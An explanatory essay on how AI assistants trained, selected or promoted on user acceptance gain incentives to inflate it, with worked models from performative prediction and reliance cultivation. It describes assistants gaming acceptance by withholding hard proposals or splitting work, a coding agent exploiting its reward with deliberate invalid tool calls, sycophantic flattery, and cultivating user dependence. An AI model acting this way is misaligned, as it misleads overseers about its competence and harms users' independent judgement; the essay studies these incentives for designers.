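# AI assistants whose authority grows with user acceptance, and the incentive to manufacture it

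## How acceptance turns into reward or permission

An AI assistant here is a program built on a large language model that makes proposals to a person, such as a line of code, a draft reply or a plan for rebooking a cancelled flight. The person accepts the proposal, changes it or rejects it. Acceptance means taking an output or approving a proposed action, and the acceptance rate is the number of accepted outputs divided by the number shown.

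Developers use these acceptances to train the model, to choose between versions of a product, or to expand the assistant's authority once users have accepted enough of its proposals. An assistant's authority is what it may do without asking first. In each case, what users accepted before shapes the assistant they deal with now, and its outputs affect how readily they accept. This cycle is called an acceptance loop. It rewards good work, because people accept good work more often than bad, but it equally rewards anything else that makes people accept. The difficulty in designing or judging such a loop is finding out how much of a rising acceptance rate comes from better work.

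### Training, promotion and product choice

Acceptance turns into reward most directly during training. In reinforcement learning, developers give each output a numerical reward and adjust the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains its Tab model this way. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Above that threshold, the expected reward keeps rising with p, and the formula doesn't account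 for why the programmer accepts. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step.

A promotion rule can change a model's permissions without changing the model itself. Gloat's *Governed autonomy*, a guide from a vendor of workplace software, sorts agents' actions into five levels. At level 3 the agent prepares an action and a manager approves it; at level 4 the agent acts, tells the manager and leaves a window for reversal. When managers approve at least 95 per cent of recommendations without modification, Gloat takes this as a sign that the action may be ready to move up a level. There is little evidence for this figure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook for engineering teams, traces a similar 95 per cent threshold to a single practitioner article that reports no measurement in support. AWS's *Closing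 the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a less direct link. An agent gains permissions through a score, and the rate at which operators reject its proposals caps the safety part of that score. If operators reject 30 per cent, safety cannot exceed 70 out of 100. Individual users also decide informally how much autonomy to grant, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to see how much they grant and how that changes with experience.

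Acceptance can also decide which version of a product ships. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot, its code-completion tool, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It has since added other measures but still uses acceptance rate to evaluate new models.

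These routes can operate together in one product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. Some expert testers then felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched the update on that basis. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A thumbs-up is a looser signal than approving an action, but user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

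Design guides also use acceptance to decide which tasks an assistant should do on its own. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco sets a target for users to accept more than 85 per cent of plans without editing them, and advises product leaders to fully automate first the tasks with high "Proceed" rates and low "Undo" rates. Yocco also measures success by the percentage of users who switch to "Act Autonomously" within seven days of successfully using the Undo button. A team that uses this measure counts growth in the assistant's authority as a success in itself.

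### What can push the rate up

People track the acceptance rate because it rises when a model's outputs improve. Users reject less when the model writes code that works or understands their requests more often.

The acceptance rate also rises when the assistant shows only suggestions that the user is likely to accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) proposes predicting which suggestions the developer will reject and removing them. There is a decent argument for this, since a bad suggestion breaks concentration. Cursor's new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same traffic, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from suggestions that programmers no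 longer had to dismiss. Filtering becomes a problem when the assistant also drops hard but valuable proposals. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a version of this problem in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a change to the reward, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

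Splitting work into easy pieces also inflates acceptance figures. Ten one-line completions are easier to accept than one ten-line function, and they count as ten acceptances instead of one. GitHub concluded that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions.

Finally, the user can change. A programmer who used to reject code without tests may stop minding. Users may also come to trust the assistant more and give the same proposal the benefit of the doubt, or they may check less carefully and approve after reading the first few lines. Some of this is healthy, because an assistant that has become more accurate deserves more trust. But trust can also reinforce itself. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, found that users accepted help more often when it better matched their state. It suggests that timely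 help may raise trust, which may in turn raise reliance, the share of a user's behaviour that follows the assistant without independent checking. The study offers this loop as a possible explanation of its result and did not test it over a long deployment.

### From 900 acceptances to the 95 per cent bar

Suppose a coding assistant makes 1,000 proposals and its user accepts 900. The team allows the assistant to commit changes without asking once its acceptance rate reaches 95 per cent. For simplicity, suppose too that the user starts out as a perfect judge, so the 900 accepted proposals are sound and the 100 rejected ones are faulty.

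If the developers improve the model so that half of the faulty proposals become sound, the user accepts 950 of 1,000 and the assistant earns its promotion in the intended way.

An assistant with perfect foresight could reach 95 per cent without improving anything, by withholding 53 of the proposals that the user would have rejected (900 / 947 is just over 95 per cent). Real predictors are less precise, so an assistant might instead withhold the 200 hardest proposals, of which the user would have accepted 140 and rejected 60. Its acceptance rate would again be 95 per cent (760 out of 800), but the user would lose 140 useful proposals on the hardest part of the work.

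An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by splitting proposals, without changing the code. If it delivers 500 of its sound proposals in three pieces each, the user clicks "accept" 1,000 more times, and the rate rises to 1,900 out of 2,000.

Alternatively, the assistant still produces 900 sound and 100 faulty proposals, but the user, now used to approving, accepts half of the faulty ones along with all the sound ones, or 950 out of 1,000.

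| What changed | Shown | Accepted | Faulty but accepted | What the log reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | A rate of 90 per cent |
| Better outputs | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | Same entries as for a less careful user |
| Only safe bets | 800 | 760 | 0 | A drop in volume; the cause is clear only if the log also counts requests and withheld proposals |
| Easy pieces | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0 | More and smaller proposals, if the log records size |
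| Less careful user | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | Same entries as for better outputs |

A team that looks only at the percentage cannot tell these cases apart. It can detect withholding and splitting by also checking counts and sizes. Even detailed click data cannot distinguish a better assistant from a less careful user, because both produce 950 acceptances and 50 rejections. Review times are weak evidence at best, since people also read clear, correct code quickly.

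The difference appears after promotion, when the user no longer looks at each change. Over the next 1,000 changes, the improved assistant commits 50 faulty ones. The assistant with the careless user commits 100, twice as many as expected from its record. The assistant that split its work also commits 100 faults in the same amount of code. The assistant that avoided hard tasks matches its record only while it keeps avoiding them.

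*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several ways to define excessive human reliance on a system. The simplest is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, which fits the careless user, whose acceptance rate is 95 per cent when accuracy is 90. This test needs an accuracy figure from outside the log, and even that figure becomes unclear if the user's taste has changed. If the user now prefers code without tests, the fifty proposals that were faulty by the old standard are fine by the new one.

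*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer may approve every database query after first correcting which customer's data it touches. An approval rate that ignores edits would then be 100 per cent. Luck also matters when the record is short. AWS computes its score over 50 actions, and an assistant with a true acceptance rate of 90 per cent would have 48 or more of 50 proposals accepted about one time in nine.

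### Incentive without intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A behaviour has an incentive if it increases the reward the system receives during training. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Describing the careless-user case as an assistant lulling its reviewer conflates the two.

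An incentive is a property of the training arrangement, and a designer can look for it on paper, usually with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the decisions to the reward through the user's state of mind, there is an incentive to influence that state of mind. The coding assistant has such a path, because the way it presents a change affects how closely users read it, which affects whether they accept it, and acceptance sets the reward.

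The system may never act on the incentive. Among the possible reasons, Carroll and colleagues mention limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and training that settles on some other adequate strategy. A system with little power over people also gains little by trying to change them. A system that optimises over many interactions has more opportunity to influence a user than one that optimises a single step.

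The behaviour also doesn't require a plan. Suppose a model sometimes describes its changes with confidence and sometimes lists its doubts, more or less at random, and users accept the confident versions slightly more often. Each round of training makes confident descriptions a little more likely. After enough rounds the doubts are gone, even though the model never needed to represent the user's attention. Composer's training produced a comparable case. Its developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a penalty by making one on a task it would probably fail, and it came to do so. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer figured this out, but the way the reward was calculated is enough to explain it.

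Selection between versions requires even less of the model. A company tests two versions for a month, ships the one with more acceptances, and repeats the process. If the versions differ in how reassuring they sound, the more reassuring one will tend to win, even if the developers never trained either of them on acceptance. A month also gives users time to change, so the test can favor a version that makes them more likely to accept later suggestions, an effect that a reward for each single suggestion leaves out.

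A rule that gives an assistant more authority once user acceptance passes a threshold does not by itself train the model, so a model with fixed weights will not become more flattering because of it. The rule still gives authority to whichever assistants have high acceptance, for whatever reason. It becomes an incentive once developers train or select on something that authority brings, such as completed tasks or the number of users who switch to autonomous mode.

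### The case for earned authority

People who build these systems know that approvals are imperfect, and they have serious reasons for using them anyway.

Users know what they want better than anyone else does. Cursor argues for training Composer on live responses because computers are easy to simulate but users are not, so using real users removes a source of error that test environments cannot avoid. It also argues that real users are hard to fool for long because they are trying to get something done, and that each exploit that turns up works like a bug report.

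The signal also takes little effort to collect. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open-source recipe, counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance and ten seconds without one as rejection, without training a separate model of human preferences. In *Earned, Not Configured*, shyanming argues that reviewers already produce a record of every accept, edit and reject, which can also serve as evidence for promoting an agent to wider permissions. The alternative is for somebody to guess on the day of deployment what the agent can handle, write the guess into a configuration file and never revisit it.

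I think the defenders' strongest argument is that trust grows in small steps that people can reverse.

 kenschachter, in *Earned Autonomy*, compares the process to hiring: a new employee does small things right, the manager checks less and eventually stops checking the tasks that the employee is clearly good at. Asking for approval of everything is no safe alternative, because people who face a constant stream of requests start to rubber-stamp them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) likewise advises organisations to begin with work where errors have minor consequences and people can reverse them. In shyanming's version, policy fixes the most authority that a type of action can ever earn, a person decides each promotion, and an incident lowers the level at once.

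Much of the argument depends on the comparison to hiring, which is weaker than it looks. The World Economic Forum also makes the comparison but calls it only structural, since agents lack moral responsibility and any stake in their reputation. In kenschachter's account, a good record is also meant to lead the user to check less. But if the user starts checking less before the promotion decision, the approvals used to justify the promotion are no longer good evidence for it. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose basing promotion on a low rate of human corrections and a person's sign-off, but they concede that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

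A fixed ceiling on authority solves part of this problem. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) observes that the session that stands to gain authority often produces the evidence for granting it, and so partly controls its own privileges. The paper proposes letting evidence adjust authority only below a limit that no performance can change. This limits the damage from a mistaken promotion but doesn't make the promotion correct, so authority below the ceiling still depends on what the approvals mean.

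### Listing the records

A designer's first task is therefore to list every place where the system records acceptance and what each record changes. Some are obvious, such as an approval button whose clicks count toward promotion, but others are easy to miss. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that an outside investigator found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It took eleven inputs, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so one key press could affect whether the next suggestion appeared.

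Each entry should state what counts as acceptance (such as a key press within ten seconds or an approval without edits), which process uses the record, what that process changes, and how soon. It should also state whether a later reversal corrects the record, because code that a user accepts and deletes the next day may otherwise still count as a success in the training data. The designer should list processes separately even when they use the same record, as when a thumbs-up both trains a model and counts toward the decision to launch it.

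## Predicting what repeated retraining on acceptance does

After listing the records of acceptance, a designer can work out what happens when a team trains a model on them, releases it, and trains the next model on how users responded. The mathematics for this comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they are about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. An assistant's predictions have a similar effect if it estimates how likely the user is to accept each suggestion and displays the likelier ones more prominently.

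### Stable and optimal models

In ordinary supervised learning, a developer has a fixed body of examples and looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss, a number for how far the predictions miss. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed examples with a distribution map, D. For any θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a model with those parameters is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

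PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can have a low performative risk either by predicting well or by bringing about data that are easy to predict.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A team can check for stability with the data it already has, but to check for optimality it has to know how users would respond to models it has never released. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected at that point give the team no reason to doubt the model, even when a better one exists.

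### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three assumptions.

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters. Plotted against θ, it is a bowl that curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so each set of data picks out one best model.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters, so slightly different data cannot pull the model somewhere very different.
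- The distribution map is not too sensitive. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they cause differ by at most εd. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

Retraining converges if ε is below γ/β. Each round then shrinks the gap to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous size. Users have to respond weakly enough to each new release that the disturbance it causes is smaller than the correction from retraining.

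If any one of these assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, every outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Users would produce this pattern if they rejected whatever an assistant labelled as popular and accepted the rest.

Large neural networks do not satisfy the first assumption, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe two ways around this in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. One restates the conditions in terms of the model's outputs, where convexity is much easier to satisfy. The other drops the convexity assumption and gives a weaker result, that retraining reaches a point where the slope of the loss is close to zero. For an assistant built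 on a language model, the original theorem therefore helps identify what matters, mainly how strongly users respond, but does not guarantee that retraining will settle.

### A biased coin as a model of acceptance

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, which also works as a very small model of acceptance. Suppose an assistant offers short completions (X = +1) and larger rewrites (X = −1) equally often. The user accepts a suggestion with probability 1/2 + mX + ktX, and the model predicts 1/2 + tX. The user's own preference for completions is m, the preference the model predicts is t, and k is how strongly the prediction influences the user, for example because the editor displays likelier suggestions more prominently. The loss is squared error, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0.

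While a model with leaning t is in use, the user's actual leaning is m + kt. Under squared loss the best prediction is the true probability, so retraining changes t to m + kt. At the stable point the old and new values agree:

t = m + kt, so t = m/(1 − k)

For the optimum, split the loss into two parts. One is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual leaning, (t − m − kt)². The other is the randomness that remains even if the prediction is exactly right, which is 1/4 − (m + kt)². It is largest when the user is equally likely to accept or reject and falls as the user becomes more decided. The sum is

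PR(t) = 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2k)t²

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) uses the same coin example and derives the same formula, whose slope is zero at t = m/(1 − 2k). This point is the minimum if k is below 1/2.

Let m = 0.1 and k = 0.3. Without the assistant's influence, the user would accept 60 per cent of completions and 40 per cent of rewrites. The first model trained on that behaviour has t = 0.1. Its release raises the user's leaning to 0.13, the next model raises it to 0.139, and the values approach 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. Each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining gap to that limit. Retraining never reaches the optimum, which is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

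| Model | t | Predicted acceptance of completions | Actual acceptance of completions | Loss from wrong predictions | Loss from randomness | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.006 | 0.219 | 0.225 |

The model with the lowest loss exaggerates how much the user likes completions. The user partly follows the exaggerated prediction, which makes the user's choices less random. This lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, find the same tradeoff in a more general model of yes-or-no outcomes, where the optimal predictions are biased but make outcomes less uncertain.

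The suggestions are equally good in every row of the table, and overall acceptance stays at 50 per cent because the user accepts fewer rewrites as they accept more completions. But if the assistant also shows only completions, its acceptance rate rises from the user's own 60 per cent to 64.3 per cent at the stable point and 67.5 per cent at the optimum, without any improvement in the suggestions.

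Unlike squared loss, a reward for acceptance alone does not penalize exaggeration. The acceptance rate for completions is 0.6 + 0.3t, which rises with t. At t = 1/2, the highest value for which the predictions are still probabilities, the model presents completions as certain to please and the user accepts 75 per cent of them.

Stronger influence widens the gap between the two kinds of model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that there is a second threshold at half the convergence limit, ε = γ/2β. Up to that point, and under a further condition that the coin example meets, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Beyond it, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even though retraining converges. In the coin example, the convergence limit is k = 1 and the second threshold is k = 1/2. Take a user with no leaning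 (m = 0) who follows predictions strongly (k = 0.6). Retraining settles on t = 0, a model that correctly predicts 50 per cent for everything and has a loss of 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A model that predicts that the user strongly prefers completions has a loss of 0.20, because the user then accepts 80 per cent of them. A model that predicts an equally strong preference for rewrites has the same loss.

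### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss, learning and steering. Suppose a team replaces model φ with model θ. The performative risk of θ is its loss on the data that φ produced, plus the change in its loss once users have responded to θ. Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second.

In the coin example, suppose the team replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On the existing logs, the new model's loss is 0.241, against 0.230 for the old one, so a test on past data would reject it. After release, the user's response lowers the new model's loss by 0.016, to 0.225. An A/B test that runs long enough for users to respond would therefore favour the new model, which steers them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists A/B tests among the ways a firm can optimise for its own effect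 on people, and notes that the distinction also applies to objectives other than accuracy.

Retraining without such a comparison is safer in one respect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a system that predicts the probabilities of events its own forecast can affect. They argue that a procedure for finding stable predictions could be safer than one that optimises the score, because the predictions are honest and the procedure doesn't choose among the possible stable points to serve a goal. In the coin example, a designer can compare predicted with actual acceptance. The two agree at the stable point, but at the optimum the model predicts 75 per cent and actual acceptance is 67.5 per cent. A gap that persists through retraining is a reason to look for steering, though an ordinary modelling error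 can also cause one.

A model can pass the check and still have changed what users do. The stable model in the table is perfectly calibrated, but it has moved acceptance of completions from 60 to 64.3 per cent. Whether plain retraining moves people depends on how they respond to predictions. In the coin example, the prediction adds to the user's own leaning. Tsoy and colleagues instead make the outcome a weighted average of the prediction and what would have happened anyway. If the prediction gets 30 per cent of the weight and acceptance again starts at 60 per cent, a model that repeats the observed rate predicts 60 per cent and leaves users there. The optimal model predicts 67.5 per cent and moves them to 62.25 per cent. The incentive to exaggerate is present under both assumptions, but plain retraining changes users only under the first.

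### How much a firm can steer

Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change people's behaviour its performative power. They define it for a given group of users, a set of actions open to the firm and a measure of distance between patterns of behaviour. Performative power is the largest expected change in users' data, averaged over the group, that any one of those actions can produce.

They prove that ordinary supervised learning on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. A firm with P close to zero therefore gains almost nothing by anticipating its influence and may as well fit a model to the data it has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

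A high P does not show that steering brings a large gain, because the bound can be very loose. In the coin example, moving from t = 0 to t = 1/2 changes about 15 decisions in 100, so P is 0.15. With L = 1, the bound allows a gain of 0.6, which is more than the entire loss. The actual difference in loss between the first model, trained on the user's unprompted behaviour, and the optimum is 0.009. The result is most useful for ruling out a large gain from steering when P is tiny.

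Hardt and colleagues also study what gives a firm this power, using a simplified market in which people adjust their behaviour to win a favourable decision from an algorithm. Power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person. Good alternatives outside the market reduce it, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can eliminate it. As the number of similar firms grows, the market approaches a stable point, whereas firms that collude can reach the optimum. An assistant that adapts to one person's habits and holds years of their project history looks closer to the monopoly than to the interchangeable services, although the model was not built for that case.

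An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing how the firm's system works. Any single action gives a lower bound, so the investigator can change one thing, such as the order of two suggestions, and measure how much users' behaviour changes. Experiments on real users are needed to find out how large these effects are in practice.

### What the loss leaves out

Performative risk measures prediction error and has no term for the user's welfare. In the coin example, the optimal model lowers acceptance of rewrites from 40 to 32.5 per cent. The loss is 0.225 whether this drop harms the user, because the rewrites fix security holes, or helps, because they break working code.

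Tsoy and colleagues give a medical example in which the two effects diverge. A company predicts how well its drug works, and patients' belief in the drug makes it work better. For an effective drug, the optimal prediction exaggerates the benefit. Patients gain from the stronger placebo effect, but the exaggeration makes it harder to find out which drug on the market is best. Deciding whether this is good for patients requires a judgement about what matters to them, which cannot be inferred from lower loss.

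### Measuring the response in a real assistant

Six years after the first paper, the field is still mostly theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map by releasing a series of models and recording how people responded to each. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records, letting simulated applicants alter some of their financial details to look less risky. Such experiments test the algorithms but give no evidence of how real people respond.

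The survey also questions when the methods are practical. Repeated retraining needs many rounds of fresh data, which makes it impractical for a bank that waits years to see which borrowers default. Code assistants can collect data much faster. Cursor, for example, can release a model and collect new responses within two hours. But short cycles help only with quick responses, not with changes in habits that take months.

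Much of the theory also lets people respond to the model's exact parameters, which users of an assistant never see. This problem doesn't arise with the coin, because the user responds only to the prediction for the suggestion at hand, and the prediction affects only whether the user accepts. The survey describes this setting, called outcome performativity, as the most promising for work with real data.

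Even here, if one model always gives completions the same prediction, nobody can tell from ordinary logs how much of their acceptance is due to the prediction. The remedy Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe is to record every prediction and vary some of them at random. In the coin example, the team could show some completions with t = 0.1 and others with t = 0.2. If users accept 63 per cent of the first group and 66 per cent of the second, k is 0.03/0.1, or 0.3. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small, the team would need about 4,000 completions in each group, which is a modest number for a widely used product.

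Kehrenberg and colleagues doubt that every problem that fits the definition needs these methods. They advise against modeling voters' reactions to make an election forecast more accurate, even though the forecast can change how people vote, because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and should not try to manipulate voters. A navigation service might do better to learn from historical traffic data or offer several routes. The same caution applies to assistants, where a team can measure k to find out whether it has a problem without then searching for the performative optimum.

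### Users with memory

The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Under this assumption, a user who has spent six months approving good suggestions would respond to a new model exactly as a newcomer does. Several extensions relax the assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Brown and others in which the next data distribution depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. Retraining still converges if the next distribution responds weakly enough to the two combined.

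In a simple version, only part of people's behaviour adjusts in each round, say a fifth in the coin example. Retraining still leads to t = 0.143, but each round closes 14 per cent of the gap instead of 70. After the first release, acceptance of completions rises from 60 to 60.6 per cent, compared with 63 in the version without memory. A team that estimated k from this round alone would get 0.06 instead of 0.3 and conclude that its users were hard to influence.

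Brown's convergence result also assumes that users end up in the same place wherever they start, so it does not cover someone who stops reading proposed changes and never resumes. Trust can also fall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by Góis and others in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the predictor and so weaken its influence. If an assistant keeps predicting 75 per cent and the result is 67.5, k might fall.

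Whether steering users is worthwhile also depends on memory. Tsoy and colleagues examine a system whose developers update it faster than people adapt, so earlier predictions have already influenced the users it makes predictions about. If the developers minimise the loss over one round, the best prediction is unbiased. Over two rounds, the best first prediction is already biased, because the bias raises the loss in the first round but makes users more predictable in the second.

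## Calculating when it pays to build reliance

A biased prediction can raise the loss in one round but lower it in the next through its effect on the user. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out when a similar trade-off benefits an assistant that people rate after every message. The assistant can only give advice, which many safety proposals treat as harmless because people are free to ignore it. Oberman objects that people may ignore it less and less. For example, a driver asks for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn on a route they could not find alone.

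Cultivation means choosing outputs that are less useful now because they raise future reliance or acceptance. The paper calculates which sequence of messages gets the most approval over the whole relationship and checks whether that sequence includes cultivation. The result describes an incentive. Whether a trained model acts on it depends partly on whether the model was trained to optimize for outcomes many rounds ahead.

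### Reliance as a running total

In each round the assistant sends one message. With probability ε the user does what the message directs, and with probability 1 − ε the user does what they would have done anyway. This ε is the user's reliance, and it changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(m)(1 − ε)

The first term is the reliance that remains after a fraction δ fades. The second is the reliance added by a message m of strength η(m), which acts only on the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the assistant, 1 − ε. Without fading, a message of strength 0.01 raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, but only from 0.5 to 0.505.

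The assistant has two kinds of message. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful, so the user approves of it less at the time. The reward in each round is the user's approval:

reward = q(m) + αε

Here q(m) is the approval that the message's content earns, and αε is the extra approval from a user who already relies on the assistant and so second-guesses it less. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. It can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues after each round, in which case γ = 0.95 means the relationship lasts 20 rounds on average.

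| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Reliance, from 0 to 1 | Starts at 0 |
| δ | Share of reliance that fades each round | 0 |
| η | Strength of a cultivating message | 0.01 |
| c | Approval lost by cultivating instead of answering | 0.1 |
| α | Extra approval from a fully reliant user | 1 |
| γ | Weight of the next round relative to this one | 0.95 |

Perdomo and colleagues use ε and γ for unrelated quantities in their theorem on retraining.

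### When a cultivating message pays for itself

The first cultivating message costs 0.1 in approval and adds 0.01 to reliance, so it adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. At γ = 0.9 the later gains are worth 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 0.09, and the message loses approval overall. At γ = 0.95 they are worth 0.19, nearly twice the cost. The break-even point is the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

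With the example's numbers, this is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At or below the threshold, an assistant that maximises approval always answers. The threshold depends strongly on how fast messages build reliance. If η is 0.1 instead of 0.01, γ* falls to 0.5.

Above the threshold, cultivation pays for a while and then stops paying, because each message has less independent behaviour left to act on. Without decay, the stopping level is

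ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

The stopping level is about 0.47 at γ = 0.95. Starting from zero, the assistant reaches it after 64 cultivating messages and then answers forever. It cultivates first because reliance gained early brings in approval for longer. The stopping level rises towards 1 as the assistant becomes more patient, and is about 0.90 at γ = 0.99.

The assistant gains little from building reliance. If an answer gets 1 unit of approval from a user with no reliance, answering forever is worth 20 in discounted approval, and the optimal policy is worth about 21.2, or 6 per cent more. The user loses far more in Oberman's worked example, where each round they choose between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, they always choose the hard task, but the assistant's answers and its cultivating messages both direct them to the easy one. At a reliance of 0.47,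 the user can count on only 53 per cent of the value they could secure alone. The example is deliberately bleak, since even the most approved answer is bad advice. An assistant that gave good advice would build the same reliance and do no damage until its advice changed.

The timing also matters for product tests. For the first 11 rounds, the cultivating assistant gets less approval per round than one that only answers, and its undiscounted total doesn't catch up until round 23. An A/B test that ended after 20 interactions per user would therefore favour the assistant that only answers, while one that ended after 30 would favour the cultivating assistant.

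Oberman concludes that a safety assessment should consider memory and the length of the relationship as well as the model's disposition, because the same reward can favour answering in one deployment and cultivating reliance in another. But as with a promotion rule, a longer relationship changes the model's behaviour only if developers train the model, or choose between versions, on approval gathered over that longer period.

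### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Now suppose that reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. A cultivating message in the first round of a session of τ rounds can pay off only in the τ − 1 rounds that remain. Cultivation is profitable only if the session is longer than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

which is about 15.6 in the example. In a 15-round session, the first cultivating message brings in 0.097 of later approval for its cost of 0.1. In a 16-round session it brings in 0.102.

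The switch at 16 is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny, because only one message is worth sending and it raises reliance to 1 per cent. The same calculation gives these optimal policies for longer sessions.

| Rounds per session | Cultivating messages | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

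If cultivating messages are ten times as strong (η = 0.1), the longest session without an incentive to cultivate falls from 15 rounds to 2. Nobody has measured η for a real assistant well enough to tell which figure is closer, so a designer could not apply the 15-round figure to a product.

### When reliance fades

People who depend on an assistant may drift back towards their own judgement once it stops encouraging them. If 5 per cent of reliance fades each round, the patience threshold rises to 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952. Cultivation is then just short of worthwhile at γ = 0.95, because the first message gains the assistant 0.097 but loses it 0.1. With 4 per cent fading, it would still be worthwhile.

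A more patient assistant, with γ = 0.99, does cultivate reliance despite the decay. Its best policy is to keep cultivating forever, because reliance would otherwise decay. Starting from zero, reliance under constant cultivation approaches η/(η + δ), which is 1/6 here, and cannot exceed it. Without decay, the same assistant would raise reliance to about 90 per cent and then stop cultivating. Decay therefore limits how reliant the user becomes, but the user keeps receiving less useful messages indefinitely.

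The formula for ε̂ is exact only without decay. With decay, it gives an upper limit on where cultivation can be worthwhile, and the true limit was lower for all four sets of values Oberman computed. For one set (η = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9), the assistant also cultivates forever, and reliance approaches two thirds.

### A check at launch, a cap and a reset

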